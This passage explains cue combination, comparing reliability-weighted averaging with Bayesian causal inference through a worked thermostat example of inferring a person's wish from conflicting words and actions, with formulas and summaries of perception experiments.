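# Averaging cues by reliability or inferring separate causes: combining words and actions that conflict

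## When words and actions point to different goals

Cue combination is the problem of estimating something hidden from several pieces of imperfect evidence. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it mainly in the senses, such as when an observer judges where an animal is from a rustle in the leaves and a glimpse of fur. The same problem comes up when one person tries to work out what another wants from their words and actions, which do not always match. In one family of models, the observer handles a mismatch by averaging the evidence, with more weight on the less noisy piece. In another, the observer also judges whether the two pieces of evidence have the same origin, and combines them only as far as that seems probable.

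A person tells a housemate what temperature they want in the living room and, a few minutes later, adjusts the thermostat by hand. The housemate, who wants to set the heating for the evening, has one cue from each channel, the words and the action. One day the person asks for 22 °C and turns the dial to 20. Another day they ask for 26 and turn it to 18. The gap between what two cues indicate is the conflict (perception researchers call it disparity), so the first day has a small conflict of 2 degrees and the second a large one of 8. Most people would attribute the small conflict to ordinary imprecision. The large one looks odd, and the two families of models treat it differently.

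### How noisy the two cues are

Neither cue gives the wanted temperature exactly. Someone who would be happiest at 21 may ask for 22 because they have only a rough idea of how warm 21 feels, and their hand may stop the dial a notch too early or too late. This random variation is called noise. Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian models of perception and action*, explain noise in the senses by imagining that the same stimulus occurs many times and produces a slightly different observation each time. Similarly, if the person at the thermostat had exactly the same wish on a hundred evenings, their requests and dial settings would both scatter around the temperature they wanted.

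Variance measures that scatter. It is the average squared distance between the requests and the wanted temperature. Its square root is the standard deviation, σ, which is easier to picture because it is in degrees. In the example, σ_W = 2 degrees for words and σ_A = 1 degree for actions. Both models usually assume that noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. If so, about two thirds of the requests fall within 2 degrees of the wanted temperature, and about two thirds of the dial settings fall within 1 degree.

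Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, define reliability as the inverse of variance, 1/σ², which gives 1/4 for the words and 1 for the hand. The hand has half the standard deviation of the words and so four times their reliability. Nothing in the mathematics makes actions inherently more reliable than speech. If a person named temperatures carefully but poked at the dial without looking, the words would be more reliable. Similarly, vision is less reliable in the dark, and hearing is less reliable in a noisy room.

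The numbers in the thermostat example assume that the noise has no bias, so the person asks for too much as often as for too little. They also assume that the errors in the two channels are independent, so an exaggerated request does not make an overshoot on the dial any more likely. The second assumption fails if, for example, a person who has just come in from the snow both asks for too much heat and turns the dial too far. Two cues that agree are then weaker evidence than they appear. Landy and colleagues note that an observer can still combine cues with correlated errors, but has to take the correlation into account when setting the weights.

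### From a cue to a belief

Noise enters when someone puts a wish into words. The housemate has to infer the wish from those words, which requires three quantities.

The likelihood of a candidate temperature is the probability of the observed cue if that candidate were the true wish. A more reliable cue separates the candidates more sharply. Suppose the person asks for 26. If they really wanted 22, the request would be 4 degrees too high, which is two standard deviations of the noise in the words. Under the normal distribution, that makes the request about seven times less probable than if they wanted 26. The dial is more reliable, so 4 degrees is four standard deviations of its noise. If the dial is at 18, that setting is about 3,000 times less probable if the person wanted 22 than if they wanted 18, although real hands probably slip more often than the normal distribution allows.

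The housemate's question is about the probability that someone who asks for 26 wants 22. This is easy to confuse with the likelihood, which is the probability that someone who wants 22 would ask for 26. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with basketball: most professional players are tall, but very few tall people are professional players.

To get from one to the other, the housemate needs a prior, which is a belief about the wanted temperature before any request or touch of the dial. In the example, the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of σ_P = 3. The housemate is therefore about two thirds sure that the wanted temperature is between 18 and 24, and about 95 per cent sure that it is between 15 and 27. Under this prior, 22 is nearly four times as probable as 26.

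The posterior is the belief after the cue. Bayes' rule, which underlies both models, gives it as the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. After the request for 26, the likelihood favours a wish for 26 over a wish for 22 by about seven to one, and the prior favours 22 by nearly four to one, so a wish for 26 is now about twice as probable as a wish for 22. If the housemate does the same multiplication for every temperature, the result is a curve that peaks at about 24.5, somewhat below the requested 26, and whose width shows how much doubt remains.

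Prior beliefs can determine what an observer concludes from the same evidence. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an observer sees a distant figure who looks like a friend. The observer concludes that it is probably the friend if the two had arranged to meet on that street, but probably a stranger if the observer believes that the friend is out of town.

### One source or two

The housemate observes only the effects of the wish, never the wish itself. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like the wish a hidden variable. The source of a cue is the hidden state that produced it, and in research on the senses that state is usually the position or size of an object. Shams and Beierholm (2010), in *Causal inference in perception*, describe someone who hears a lion roar while looking at something furry in the foliage. One lion may account for both the sight and the sound, or a second lion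 may be roaring out of view. The sight helps the listener locate the roar if there is one lion, but misleads the listener if there are two.

The source of a person's words or actions is a goal or a preference, so two cues from one person can have separate sources. Suppose a host is expecting a dinner guest who likes a warm house. The host says the living room should be at 26°C because the guest would like that, but then, hot from cooking, turns the thermostat down to 18°C. The host's words reflect the guest's preference, while the action reflects the host's own comfort. Both cues may be accurate about the temperature each person prefers, and a compromise in the low twenties would suit neither of them.

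In a slip of the tongue, by contrast, someone who wants 19 and means to ask for 19 says 26. The words and actions then have a single source, and the error is very large. The housemate sees the same two numbers as in the dinner case and cannot tell the cases apart for certain from those numbers alone, but the two explanations differ in probability. With a σ_W of 2, an error of 7 degrees is very rare, while two unrelated preferences can easily lie 8 degrees apart.

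"Separate" also has a stricter meaning in the models than in conversation. In the standard version the two sources are independent, so the housemate would learn nothing new about the speaker's preference from knowing the guest's. That assumption may be roughly true of two lions in a forest, but it is doubtful for two preferences in the same household, since a host who likes a cool room may well assume that guests do too. Shams and Beierholm report that some perception researchers have relaxed the assumption and let the observer choose between correlated and independent sources. The thermostat example uses the standard version because it is the simplest one that can represent the dinner case.

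Before comparing the two cues, the housemate has some expectation that a single wish lies behind both. The example assumes a value of 0.8 for this common-cause prior, p_common. A high value seems reasonable when one person speaks and acts in the same room within a few minutes. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) point out that outside the laboratory the prior would vary with timing, context and experience. Their subjects located flashes and bursts of noise, and the value that best fitted their answers averaged only 0.28.

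The notation follows that of Körding and colleagues, with words and actions in place of vision and hearing. (In their paper the subscript A stands for auditory.)

| Symbol | Meaning in the thermostat example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x_W | temperature the words indicate | 22 (small conflict), 26 (large conflict) |
| x_A | temperature the hand indicates | 20 (small conflict), 18 (large conflict) |
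| σ_W | standard deviation of the noise in words | 2 |
| σ_A | standard deviation of the noise in actions | 1 |
| mean of the prior | wanted temperature the housemate expects beforehand | 21 |
| σ_P | standard deviation of the prior | 3 |
| p_common | probability, before comparing the cues, that they share a source | 0.8 |

### The two models

Both models come from research on how people and other animals combine their senses.

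In reliability-weighted averaging, the observer assumes that the two cues have one source. The estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more reliable cue, so in the thermostat example it is closer to the dial setting than to the request.

In a causal inference model, the observer uses the size of the conflict and p_common to calculate the probability that the cues have one source. The final estimate is an average of the best estimate assuming one source and the best estimate assuming two, each weighted by the probability that its assumption is true.

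The first model is also called forced fusion, because the observer cannot keep the cues separate. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, write that averaging predicts many multisensory phenomena but, because it assumes a common source, cannot explain how perception changes when sights and sounds move apart in space or time. The second model drops that assumption and averages the cues only in the case where they share a source. If p_common is set to 1, it becomes forced fusion. In medicine and economics, "causal inference" means estimating the effect of a treatment, but here it means only inferring whether two cues have one source or two, and what each source is.

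The mathematics of combining sensory cues needs little change to apply to other people's minds. In *Cue Integration*, Zaki (2013) gives the example of a woman who is sobbing uncontrollably and has just won an Olympic gold medal. The sobbing suggests misery, but the medal suggests joy. According to Zaki, most perceivers judge her to be happy because winning a medal is tied more reliably to happiness than crying is to sadness. This is the logic of the first model, applied to a feeling instead of an object's position. Zaki does not consider whether the cues might reflect two different feelings, such as joy at the medal and grief over something else. The second model adds that possibility.

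Zaki argues that judgements about the medallist's happiness can be modelled even though nobody can measure her happiness as exactly as an experimenter can measure the light falling on a screen. The model describes the perceiver, so it needs only the probabilities that the perceiver believes in, whether or not they are correct. In the thermostat example, σ_W, σ_A, σ_P and p_common are likewise the housemate's assumptions about the other person. If those assumptions are wrong, the housemate can follow Bayes' rule and still set the heating to the wrong temperature.

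## Averaging cues by their reliability

A housemate who assumes that the request and the dial setting both come from the same wish only has to decide how much to trust each one. In reliability-weighted averaging, the housemate can work this out with a short formula.

### Deriving the weights

Let s be the wanted temperature, and let x_1 and x_2 be two cues to it. Each cue equals s plus a random error. The errors average out to zero, have variances σ_1² and σ_2², and are independent of each other. The observer combines the cues into an estimate ŝ:

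ŝ = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2

Over many evenings this estimate averages (w_1 + w_2) s. An unbiased estimate has to average s, whatever s happens to be, so the two weights must add up to one. That leaves a single number to choose: if the first cue gets a weight of w, the second gets 1 − w. Independent errors have variances that add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance of ŝ = w²σ_1² + (1 − w)²σ_2²

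As w rises from 0 to 1, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest where its slope, 2wσ_1² − 2(1 − w)σ_2², is zero. Solving for w gives σ_2²/(σ_1² + σ_2²), which is the first cue's share of the total reliability. The same holds for any number of cues:

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

Landy and colleagues credit the result to a 1937 paper by the statistician William Cochran, who was working on how to pool a series of similar experiments. With the best weights in place, the variance of the estimate from two cues is:

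σ_1²σ_2² / (σ_1² + σ_2²)

This is always smaller than either cue's own variance, and the reliability of the estimate is simply the sum of the two reliabilities. No other weights do better. If w_best is the weight from the formula, the variance for any weight w can be rewritten as:

variance of ŝ = σ_1²σ_2² / (σ_1² + σ_2²) + (σ_1² + σ_2²)(w − w_best)²

The last term is a square, so it is zero at the best weight and positive everywhere else. It is very small close to the best weight, so an observer whose weights are slightly off loses hardly any precision. This makes it difficult to detect wrong weights by measuring precision alone.

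None of this requires the noise to be normally distributed. If it is, the weighted average is also the temperature that maximizes the product of the two likelihoods, and no unbiased estimate has a lower variance. Much of the research therefore calls the rule maximum-likelihood estimation, or MLE.

### The same confidence on both days

In the thermostat example, the reliabilities are 1 for the action and 1/4 for the words, so the action gets a weight of 0.8 and the words get 0.2. The estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 22 = 20.4 degrees on the day of the small conflict, and 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 26 = 19.6 degrees on the day of the large one. These estimates leave out the housemate's prior. Including it as a third cue, at 21 degrees with a reliability of 1/9, would change them by about a tenth of a degree at most.

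The reliability-weighted average has a variance of 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.89 degrees. This is about a tenth lower than the 1 degree the dial would give alone. An equally weighted average would have a standard deviation of 1.12 degrees, so the housemate would do better to ignore the words.

The standard deviation is 0.89 on both days. The formula for the variance contains σ_1 and σ_2 but not x_1 or x_2, so the distance between the cues doesn't affect it. On the day of the large conflict, a housemate who follows the rule is about 95 per cent sure that the person wants a temperature between 17.8 and 21.4 degrees. The 95 per cent range is equally wide on the other day, and would be even if the person had asked for 40 degrees and turned the dial to 10.

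The likelihoods show where the conflict goes. Under the normal distribution, a candidate temperature s becomes less probable as its squared distance from each cue grows, measured in units of that cue's variance. With σ_ŝ as the standard deviation of the estimate, the two distances can be regrouped:

(x_W − s)²/σ_W² + (x_A − s)²/σ_A² = (s − ŝ)²/σ_ŝ² + (x_W − x_A)²/(σ_W² + σ_A²)

The first term on the right determines how the candidates compare. The second depends only on the conflict between the cues, so it is the same for every candidate and cancels when the housemate rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It is 0.8 on the first day and 12.8 on the second, and its size is evidence about whether the two cues belong together. If a single wish were behind both, noise would put the words and the dial at least 2 degrees apart on more than one evening in three, but at least 8 degrees apart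 on only about one evening in 3,000. The rule ignores this difference because it assumes a single wish.

### When an assumption fails

The formulas are correct if both cues come from the same source, neither is biased, their errors are independent and the observer knows their variances. The consequences vary a good deal depending on which assumption is wrong.

If the cues have two sources, as when the host speaks for the guest but sets the dial to suit themselves, the average no longer estimates either person's preferred temperature. It puts the room at 19.6 degrees, 1.6 too warm for the host and 6.4 too cold for the guest. If the host made the request more carefully and set the dial with a steadier hand, the housemate would only become more certain of a temperature that is wrong for both the host and the guest.

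An average can be just as far off when there is one source but one of the cues is misleading. Landy and colleagues describe a surface whose texture suggests a slant of 60 degrees, while the difference between the two eyes' images suggests no slant. If both cues are equally reliable, the average is 30 degrees, which fits neither. They think the conflict more likely arises because the viewer has wrongly assumed that the texture is even, in which case the viewer should discount the texture.

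Averaging reduces random errors, but a constant error in one cue shifts the estimate in proportion to that cue's weight. If the person at the thermostat habitually asks for 3 degrees more than they want, the estimate is 0.6 degrees too high every evening, and the standard deviation of 0.89 doesn't include this bias. In another example from Landy and colleagues, someone wears spectacles that add 20 degrees to the visible slant of every surface. A flat surface then appears to slant by 20 degrees if the person only sees it, 0 if they only feel it, and 10 if they do both, so its apparent slant changes when they touch it or let go.

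Correlated errors can reverse the value of a cue. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in words and actions, which is positive if a person who has come in from the snow overdoes both. The best weight for the words becomes:

w_W = (σ_A² − ρσ_Wσ_A) / (σ_W² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Wσ_A)

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the request's weight to exactly zero. If a housemate overlooks the correlation and keeps the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.06 degrees, which is worse than using the dial alone, but the housemate believes it is 0.89. At higher correlations the weight becomes negative, as *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* (Ernst, 2006) also describes. If the snow raises the request about twice as much as it raises the dial setting, a request well above the dial is a sign that the dial is too high as well, so the best estimate lies below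 both.

Finally, the housemate may have the variances wrong. If they mistakenly think the words are more reliable than the hand, they swap the weights, and their estimate has a standard deviation of 1.61 degrees. The formula still gives 0.89 because it uses the variances the observer believes are correct. Landy and colleagues point out that reliability changes from moment to moment with viewing distance and other conditions, so estimating it is itself a cue combination problem.

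### A bar seen and felt

To test whether people follow the rule, an experimenter has to know how noisy each cue is for each person. Ernst describes how he and Martin Banks did this in an experiment published in 2002. Four people looked at a horizontal bar, gripped it between finger and thumb, or did both, and judged its height. The bar was virtual. A mirror showed them a three-dimensional image made of random dots, and two motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb as a solid object would. The experimenters could therefore make a bar look 58 mm tall and feel 52 mm tall. The bar stood out 3 cm from its background, and they could make the image less reliable by scattering the dots in depth over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of that distance.

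Participants used one sense at a time, either seeing or feeling two bars in turn, and said which was taller. The threshold was the difference in height at which they picked the taller bar 84 per cent of the time, and it equals √2 times the standard deviation of a single judgement. For touch, the threshold was about 8.5 per cent of the average height of 55 mm, or nearly 5 mm. For vision, it rose from 4 per cent with a clean image to 20 per cent with the noisiest image.

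These thresholds determine both variances, so the formulas predict the results of combining the senses without any free parameters. The table gives the visual weights Ernst reports as predictions and the height each implies for a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall.

| Noise in the image | Predicted weight of vision | Predicted apparent height |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 56.7 mm |
| 67% | 0.75 | 56.5 mm |
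| 133% | 0.48 | 54.9 mm |
| 200% | 0.16 | 53.0 mm |

In the main experiment, participants saw and felt both bars. One, the consistent bar, had the same seen and felt height. In the other, the two heights differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm, in either direction, around an average of 55 mm. The experimenters varied the height of the consistent bar to find where people called it taller half the time, and took this as the height at which the two bars seemed equal. If a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall matches a consistent bar of 55 mm, vision has a weight of one half.

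The observed weights were close to the predicted ones at all four noise levels. Vision dominated when the image was clean, and touch dominated when it was noisiest. Since the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, participants must have adjusted their weights within the second that each bar was present, rather than fixing them beforehand.

Matching weights do not prove that participants average the two senses. A participant who relied on vision alone in 78 per cent of trials and on touch alone in the rest would produce the same average weight. But switching this way would never make them more precise than using the better sense alone, whereas the rule predicts a gain in precision, so Ernst regards the thresholds as a stronger test than the weights. The gain should be greatest when the senses are about equally reliable, as they were at 133 per cent noise, where the threshold should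 be about 30 per cent lower than for either sense alone. The observed thresholds were again close to the predictions.

The largest conflict was 6 mm, or 11 per cent of the bar's height, and when asked afterwards, none of the participants had noticed any conflict. The thresholds can be used to calculate the standard deviation of the difference between the seen and felt heights that noise alone would produce. Six millimetres is between 0.7 and 1.6 times that standard deviation. In the thermostat example, the small conflict is 0.9 times the corresponding standard deviation and the large one is 3.6 times. The experiment therefore supports the estimate of 20.4 degrees for the small conflict, but it did not test conflicts relatively as large as the one that gave the estimate of 19.6. Ernst and Banks wrote that at larger differences they might have found people discounting one of the senses.

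### What remains of the separate cues

If people fused two cues completely, they would keep only the average. The housemate could not distinguish a request for 26 with a dial at 18 from a request and a dial setting that were both 19.6. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining sensory information*, looked for this loss by giving people three objects and asking them to pick out the one that differed from the other two. In some trials the experimenters raised one cue and lowered the other, so the average stayed the same. Someone with access only to the average should fail these trials, even when each change would be obvious by itself.

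Hillis and colleagues tested this with size, which people saw and felt, and with the slant of a surface, which people judged from two visual cues, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. When the two slant cues changed in opposite directions, people missed some differences they would have seen with a single cue. The researchers found no such loss between sight and touch, and concluded that fusion is mandatory within vision but not between the senses.

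Ernst, one of the experimenters, later described the contrast as a matter of degree, because fusion was incomplete even within vision, and sight and touch still influenced each other. He also reports an experiment in which people compared a bar they both saw and felt with one they only saw, and were told to ignore what they felt. They could not ignore it entirely, but the weights they gave the two senses changed when the comparison bar was one they only felt. The weights would have stayed the same if a single fused height were all they had.

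Ernst's explanation keeps the averaging but makes it partial. He proposes that people have a "coupling prior" about how far two cues can differ when they describe the same object. If the prior allows no difference, the result is forced fusion. If it allows differences of any size, the cues stay independent. In between, each cue shifts the other part of the way toward itself. Signals from the eye and hand easily become misaligned, and people correct the mismatch within seconds, which they could not do if they had no access to it. The two visual cues to slant drift apart much more slowly, so fusing them does less harm. However, a coupling prior of fixed width pulls the cues together by the same proportion however large the conflict is, so it does not account for people who combine two cues when they are close and separate them when they are far apart.

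The findings on sight and touch are probably the better guide for words and actions. A listener can usually repeat what a person said and describe what they did, so the listener can notice the conflict whatever estimate they form.

### Too much weight on vision

Until recently the evidence for the rule looked strong. In *Reliability-Weighted Integration of Audiovisual Signals Can Be Modulated by Top-down Attention*, Rohe and Noppeney (2018) called it "well established" that people weight signals near-optimally. A year later Noppeney co-wrote a study that found otherwise. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) set out to replicate a 2004 experiment in which David Alais and David Burr asked six people to locate flashes and clicks and found good agreement with the rule. The new study had 36 participants,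 and the researchers registered their method and analysis before collecting any data.

Meijer and colleagues showed participants a faint blob and played a short burst of noise, twice in succession, and asked whether the second pair was to the left or right of the first. They adjusted the size of the blob for each person until vision and hearing were about equally reliable, so the rule predicted weights near one half. In some pairs they separated the blob and the sound by one auditory threshold. Because the two senses were matched, this separation was almost exactly the standard deviation of the gap that sensory noise would produce anyway, which makes it close to the small conflict in the thermostat example. To encourage participants to assume a single source, the researchers told them that somebody was hitting the back of the screen with a metal stick.

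The combined judgements were as precise as predicted, but people gave vision more weight than its reliability justified. The average departure from the predicted weight was about as large as the standard deviation of the departures across participants, and the departure was individually significant in 20 of the 36 people. Both results can be true because an error in the weights has little effect on precision. With two equally reliable cues, a weight that is off by 0.1 raises the variance by only 4 per cent, which would be very hard to detect, but it shifts the apparent location by a tenth of the conflict between the cues. Meijer and colleagues confirmed with simulations that weights are a much more sensitive test than precision.

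Meijer and colleagues offer three explanations for the overweighting of vision. People may believe from long experience that vision is the better guide to location, and apply that belief even to a blurred blob. Vision may become sharper when a sound accompanies the image, in which case the trials with vision alone underestimate how sharp it is. Or people may be unsure that the blob and the noise have one source, and may rely on vision when they doubt it. Meijer and colleagues favour the last explanation. Thirteen participants said they had sometimes perceived two separate locations, and seven volunteered that they then reported where they had seen the blob. But the overweighting was also present among the 23 who had never noticed a conflict. People can be unsure about the source without being aware of it, but a lifelong trust in vision would explain this finding equally well, so the experiment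 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

FORRT's *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study as the only replication of Alais and Burr's experiment and marks it as "failed". That label oversimplifies the result, since one of the two predictions held. Alais and Burr had also given their participants extensive practice at locating sounds, which may have taught them to trust their hearing more than the newcomers in the replication did.

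### Replies and newer tests

Landy and colleagues had already set out a general defence in 2011, after a few studies had reported weights that did not fit. They argue that natural selection and learning make poor performance unlikely in tasks that matter to the organism, so a misfit more often means that the experimenter has misdescribed the task or overlooked a cue. Their example is a 1993 study by David Buckley and John Frisby, which found that people judging the depth of a ridge relied much more on the difference between the two eyes' images when the ridge was a real object than when it was an image on a computer screen. The experimenters had not counted a further cue, the eye's focus, which indicated that the screen was flat. Leaving it out made the weights seem to change with no change in reliability. When Frisby and Buckley had people look through pinholes, which make everything about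 equally sharp, the results for real ridges came to resemble those for the screen.

The defence is convincing there because the missing cue led to a new prediction, which held. Without such a test, the defence could excuse almost any result. Landy and colleagues also warn that noise entering after the cues are combined inflates both single-cue variances and pushes the predicted weights towards one half. Such noise cannot explain much of what Meijer and colleagues found, since they had matched the two senses and the predicted weights were already near one half.

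Newer experiments support the direction of the rule more than its exact numbers. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), thirty people judged how heavy objects were by sight, by touch or by both. With both, they were more precise than with the better single cue, but less precise than the variance formula predicts. Meijer and colleagues, by contrast, had found precision to be as predicted. Six of the thirty people did better with a single cue, although measurement noise may explain some of these cases.

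*Learning new perceptual skills* reports a test of how people weight cues when judging depth, again with small conflicts. When the experimenters made the difference between the two eyes' images noisier, participants immediately gave it less weight. They did so whether the other cue was an object's familiar size or a sound they had only just learned to interpret as a sign of depth.

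## Inferring whether two cues share a cause

The experiments that support averaging used small conflicts, which give people little reason to stop averaging. An 8-degree conflict is a good reason to stop, but a housemate who averages ignores it. In the causal inference model, the housemate uses the conflict to estimate the probability that the request and the dial setting came from a single wish.

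The equations below are adapted from Körding and colleagues. They use the symbols of the thermostat example, and the prior is centred on 21 degrees instead of on the point straight ahead of the observer.

### How one wish or two produce a pair of cues

The model starts from a recipe for producing cues, which statisticians call a generative model. The housemate believes that each evening goes through three steps:

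1. Chance settles the number of sources, C. There is one source (C = 1) with probability p_common, and otherwise there are two (C = 2).
2. If C = 1, one wanted temperature s comes from the prior, and both the words and the action reflect it. If C = 2, two temperatures, s_W and s_A, come from the same prior independently of each other.
3. Noise with a standard deviation of σ_W turns the temperature behind the words into a request, x_W. Noise with a standard deviation of σ_A turns the temperature behind the action into a dial setting, x_A.

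The recipe describes only what the housemate expects to see and how often. It doesn't imply that anyone tosses a coin before speaking. In the recipe, the two sources are either identical or unrelated, whereas under Ernst's coupling prior they are usually close together.

Suppose the housemate imagines 10,000 evenings generated this way, about 8,000 with one wish and 2,000 with two. On the evenings with one wish, only noise separates the words from the dial, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees. On the evenings with two, the difference between the wishes adds to the noise and raises the standard deviation to 4.8 degrees. A gap of 8 degrees or more occurs on about 3 of the 8,000 evenings with one wish and about 190 of the 2,000 with two. Two wishes are therefore much more likely after such a gap, even though one wish is four times as common overall. Gaps of 2 degrees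 or less occur on about 5,000 evenings with one wish and 650 with two.

### Weighing one source against two

The exact calculation uses the two temperatures themselves as well as the gap between them. For each structure, the housemate needs the probability of this particular pair of cues. With one source, the wanted temperature is unknown, so the calculation goes through every temperature it could be, multiplies its prior by the two likelihoods, and adds up the results:

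p(x_W, x_A | C = 1) = ∫ p(x_W | s) p(x_A | s) p(s) ds

With two sources, each cue has its own unknown temperature, and the calculation splits into two separate sums:

p(x_W, x_A | C = 2) = ∫ p(x_W | s_W) p(s_W) ds_W × ∫ p(x_A | s_A) p(s_A) ds_A

These are the marginal likelihoods of the two structures. Every factor in them is a normal distribution, so both have exact solutions. With μ as the mean of the prior:

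p(x_W, x_A | C = 1) = exp(−M_1/2) / (2π√D)

D = σ_W²σ_A² + σ_W²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P²

M_1 = [(x_W − x_A)²σ_P² + (x_W − μ)²σ_A² + (x_A − μ)²σ_W²] / D

p(x_W, x_A | C = 2) = exp(−M_2/2) / (2π√[(σ_W² + σ_P²)(σ_A² + σ_P²)])

M_2 = (x_W − μ)²/(σ_W² + σ_P²) + (x_A − μ)²/(σ_A² + σ_P²)

M_1 and M_2 measure how badly each structure fits, even with the best-fitting temperatures. M_1 uses the single temperature that fits best. It is the sum of three squared distances, which are how many standard deviations the request, the dial setting and the temperature itself are from their expected values. M_2 is the same kind of sum when each cue has its own best-fitting temperature.

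Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a common cause. If L_1 and L_2 are the marginal likelihoods with one source and with two:

P(C = 1 | x_W, x_A) = p_common L_1 / [p_common L_1 + (1 − p_common) L_2]

| | Small conflict (22 and 20) | Large conflict (26 and 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit with one source, M_1 | 0.84 | 13.0 |
| Misfit with two sources, M_2 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| L_1 / L_2 | 1.17 | 0.010 |
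| Odds of one source before comparing the cues | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Probability of a common cause | 0.82 | 0.04 |

On the day of the large conflict, the best single temperature is 19.7 degrees. If the person wanted that temperature, they asked for 6.3 degrees too much, which is more than three standard deviations of the noise in their words, and also set the dial 1.7 degrees too low. If they instead had two wishes, 24.5 degrees behind the words and 18.3 behind the dial, the request was only 1.5 degrees too high and the dial 0.3 too low, and neither temperature is unusual to want. A large gap therefore favours two sources, because a single source can explain it only with a large amount of noise, which is rare.

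The evidence from the small conflict favours one wish, even though two wishes fit that conflict slightly better too. Two independent wishes could produce a much wider range of pairs of cues than one wish could, so each ordinary pair gets a smaller share of the probability. With the values in the example, the denominators of the marginal likelihoods are in a ratio of 7 to 11.4, which favours one wish by a factor of 1.6 whatever the cues are. This factor outweighs one wish's slightly worse fit on the first day but makes little difference on the second.

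A large conflict can reduce the probability of a common cause almost to zero, but agreement doesn't raise it by much. If the words and the dial both indicate exactly 20 degrees, the probability only rises from 0.80 to 0.87, because many people like a room at about 20, so two unrelated wishes would often match. If both indicate 27, which few people want, it rises to 0.96. Körding and colleagues mention a similar inference outside perception, in which several cases of the same rare cancer in a small town make people suspect a common cause.

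### Why no fixed gap counts as large

Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees. Two wishes become more probable than one if the request is above about 25.1 degrees or below about 14.1. These thresholds are 5.1 degrees above the dial setting and 5.9 below it. The gaps differ because the prior is centred on 21, one degree warmer than the dial setting.

The tipping point moves much further when the housemate changes an assumption. Suppose that, on the day of the large conflict, the housemate thinks the person is vague about temperatures and raises σ_W from 2 to 4. The probability of a common cause rises from 0.04 to 0.58, because an error of 6 degrees is now quite ordinary. With the dial at 20 and words this vague, the odds become even only when the request reaches 31.3 degrees. If σ_W is 8, the probability for the large conflict is 0.76, close to the 0.80 that the housemate started with, because such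 a vague request gives almost no information about the wanted temperature or about whether it has the same source as the dial setting.

The conclusion also depends on the common-cause prior. With σ_W back at 2, the large conflict is about 100 times as probable with two wishes as with one. A housemate who starts 99 per cent sure that there is one wish ends up near 50 per cent, and a housemate who starts at 50 per cent ends up at 1 per cent. So two people can see the same request and dial setting, apply the same rule correctly, and still disagree about whether the person has contradicted themselves.

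If the spread of preferences, σ_P, rises from 3 degrees to 10, the probability of a common cause in the small conflict rises from 0.82 to 0.93. When people's preferences vary that widely, two unrelated wishes rarely fall within 2 degrees of each other, so a near match is better evidence of a single wish. In the large conflict, the probability barely changes.

It is possible to simplify the calculation by using only the size of the gap. Körding and Tenenbaum, in *Causal inference in sensorimotor integration*, do this for sights and sounds, on the grounds that the probability of a common cause depends mostly on the distance between the cues and only weakly on where they are. With Δ as the gap, their rule is:

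P(same source | Δ) / P(different sources | Δ) = [p_common / (1 − p_common)] × [p(Δ | same source) / p(Δ | different sources)]

In the thermostat example, the shortcut gives 0.86 for the small conflict and 0.05 for the large one, close to the exact values of 0.82 and 0.04. It is less accurate when both cues indicate an unusual temperature, because it treats agreement on 27 the same as agreement on 20.

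A designer could simplify further by combining the cues when the gap between them is below a cut-off and separating them when it is above. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares such a cut-off with the full calculation in software that locates sounds. One program estimated the direction of the sound, and another found objects in the video that could have made the sound. The comparison covers sounds for which at least one such object was in view, but only a third of these sounds came from somewhere on the screen. The table shows the average error in direction.

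| Rule | All sounds | Source on screen | Source off screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use sound only | 30.4° | 28.2° | 31.0° |
| Always combine | 61.5° | 12.7° | 89.2° |
| Combine if the gap is under 20° | 29.6° | 26.2° | 31.0° |
| Causal inference | 29.5° | 25.4° | 31.2° |

Always combining was by far the best rule when the source was visible, but it produced very large errors when the source wasn't. Causal inference avoided those errors but gained only 2.8 of the 15.4 degrees that vision could have contributed. Overall, it barely beat the cut-off. The small margin makes sense because Lee and colleagues gave every sound the same noise values and the same prior, which leaves little for a flexible threshold to adapt to. Their values still don't imply a single cut-off, since the odds of a common cause are even at a gap of about 29 degrees with one suitable object in view, but at about 25 when there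 is a second one far away, because the prior has to cover both objects. A cut-off should do worse where reliability changes from case to case, as it does between a careful speaker and a vague one.

### Turning the probability into an estimate

The housemate still needs a temperature. If there were certainly one source, the best estimate would be the reliability-weighted average, with the prior as a third cue:

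ŝ_1 = (x_W/σ_W² + x_A/σ_A² + μ/σ_P²) / (1/σ_W² + 1/σ_A² + 1/σ_P²)

If there were certainly two, the housemate would ignore the dial when estimating the temperature behind the words, and ignore the words when estimating the temperature behind the action:

ŝ_W,2 = (x_W/σ_W² + μ/σ_P²) / (1/σ_W² + 1/σ_P²)

ŝ_A,2 = (x_A/σ_A² + μ/σ_P²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_P²)

The housemate is not certain of either, so they need a rule for using these estimates together with the probability of a common cause. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, compare three such rules.

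In model averaging, the housemate weights each estimate by the probability of its structure. With p as the probability of a common cause:

ŝ_W = p ŝ_1 + (1 − p) ŝ_W,2

ŝ_A = p ŝ_1 + (1 − p) ŝ_A,2

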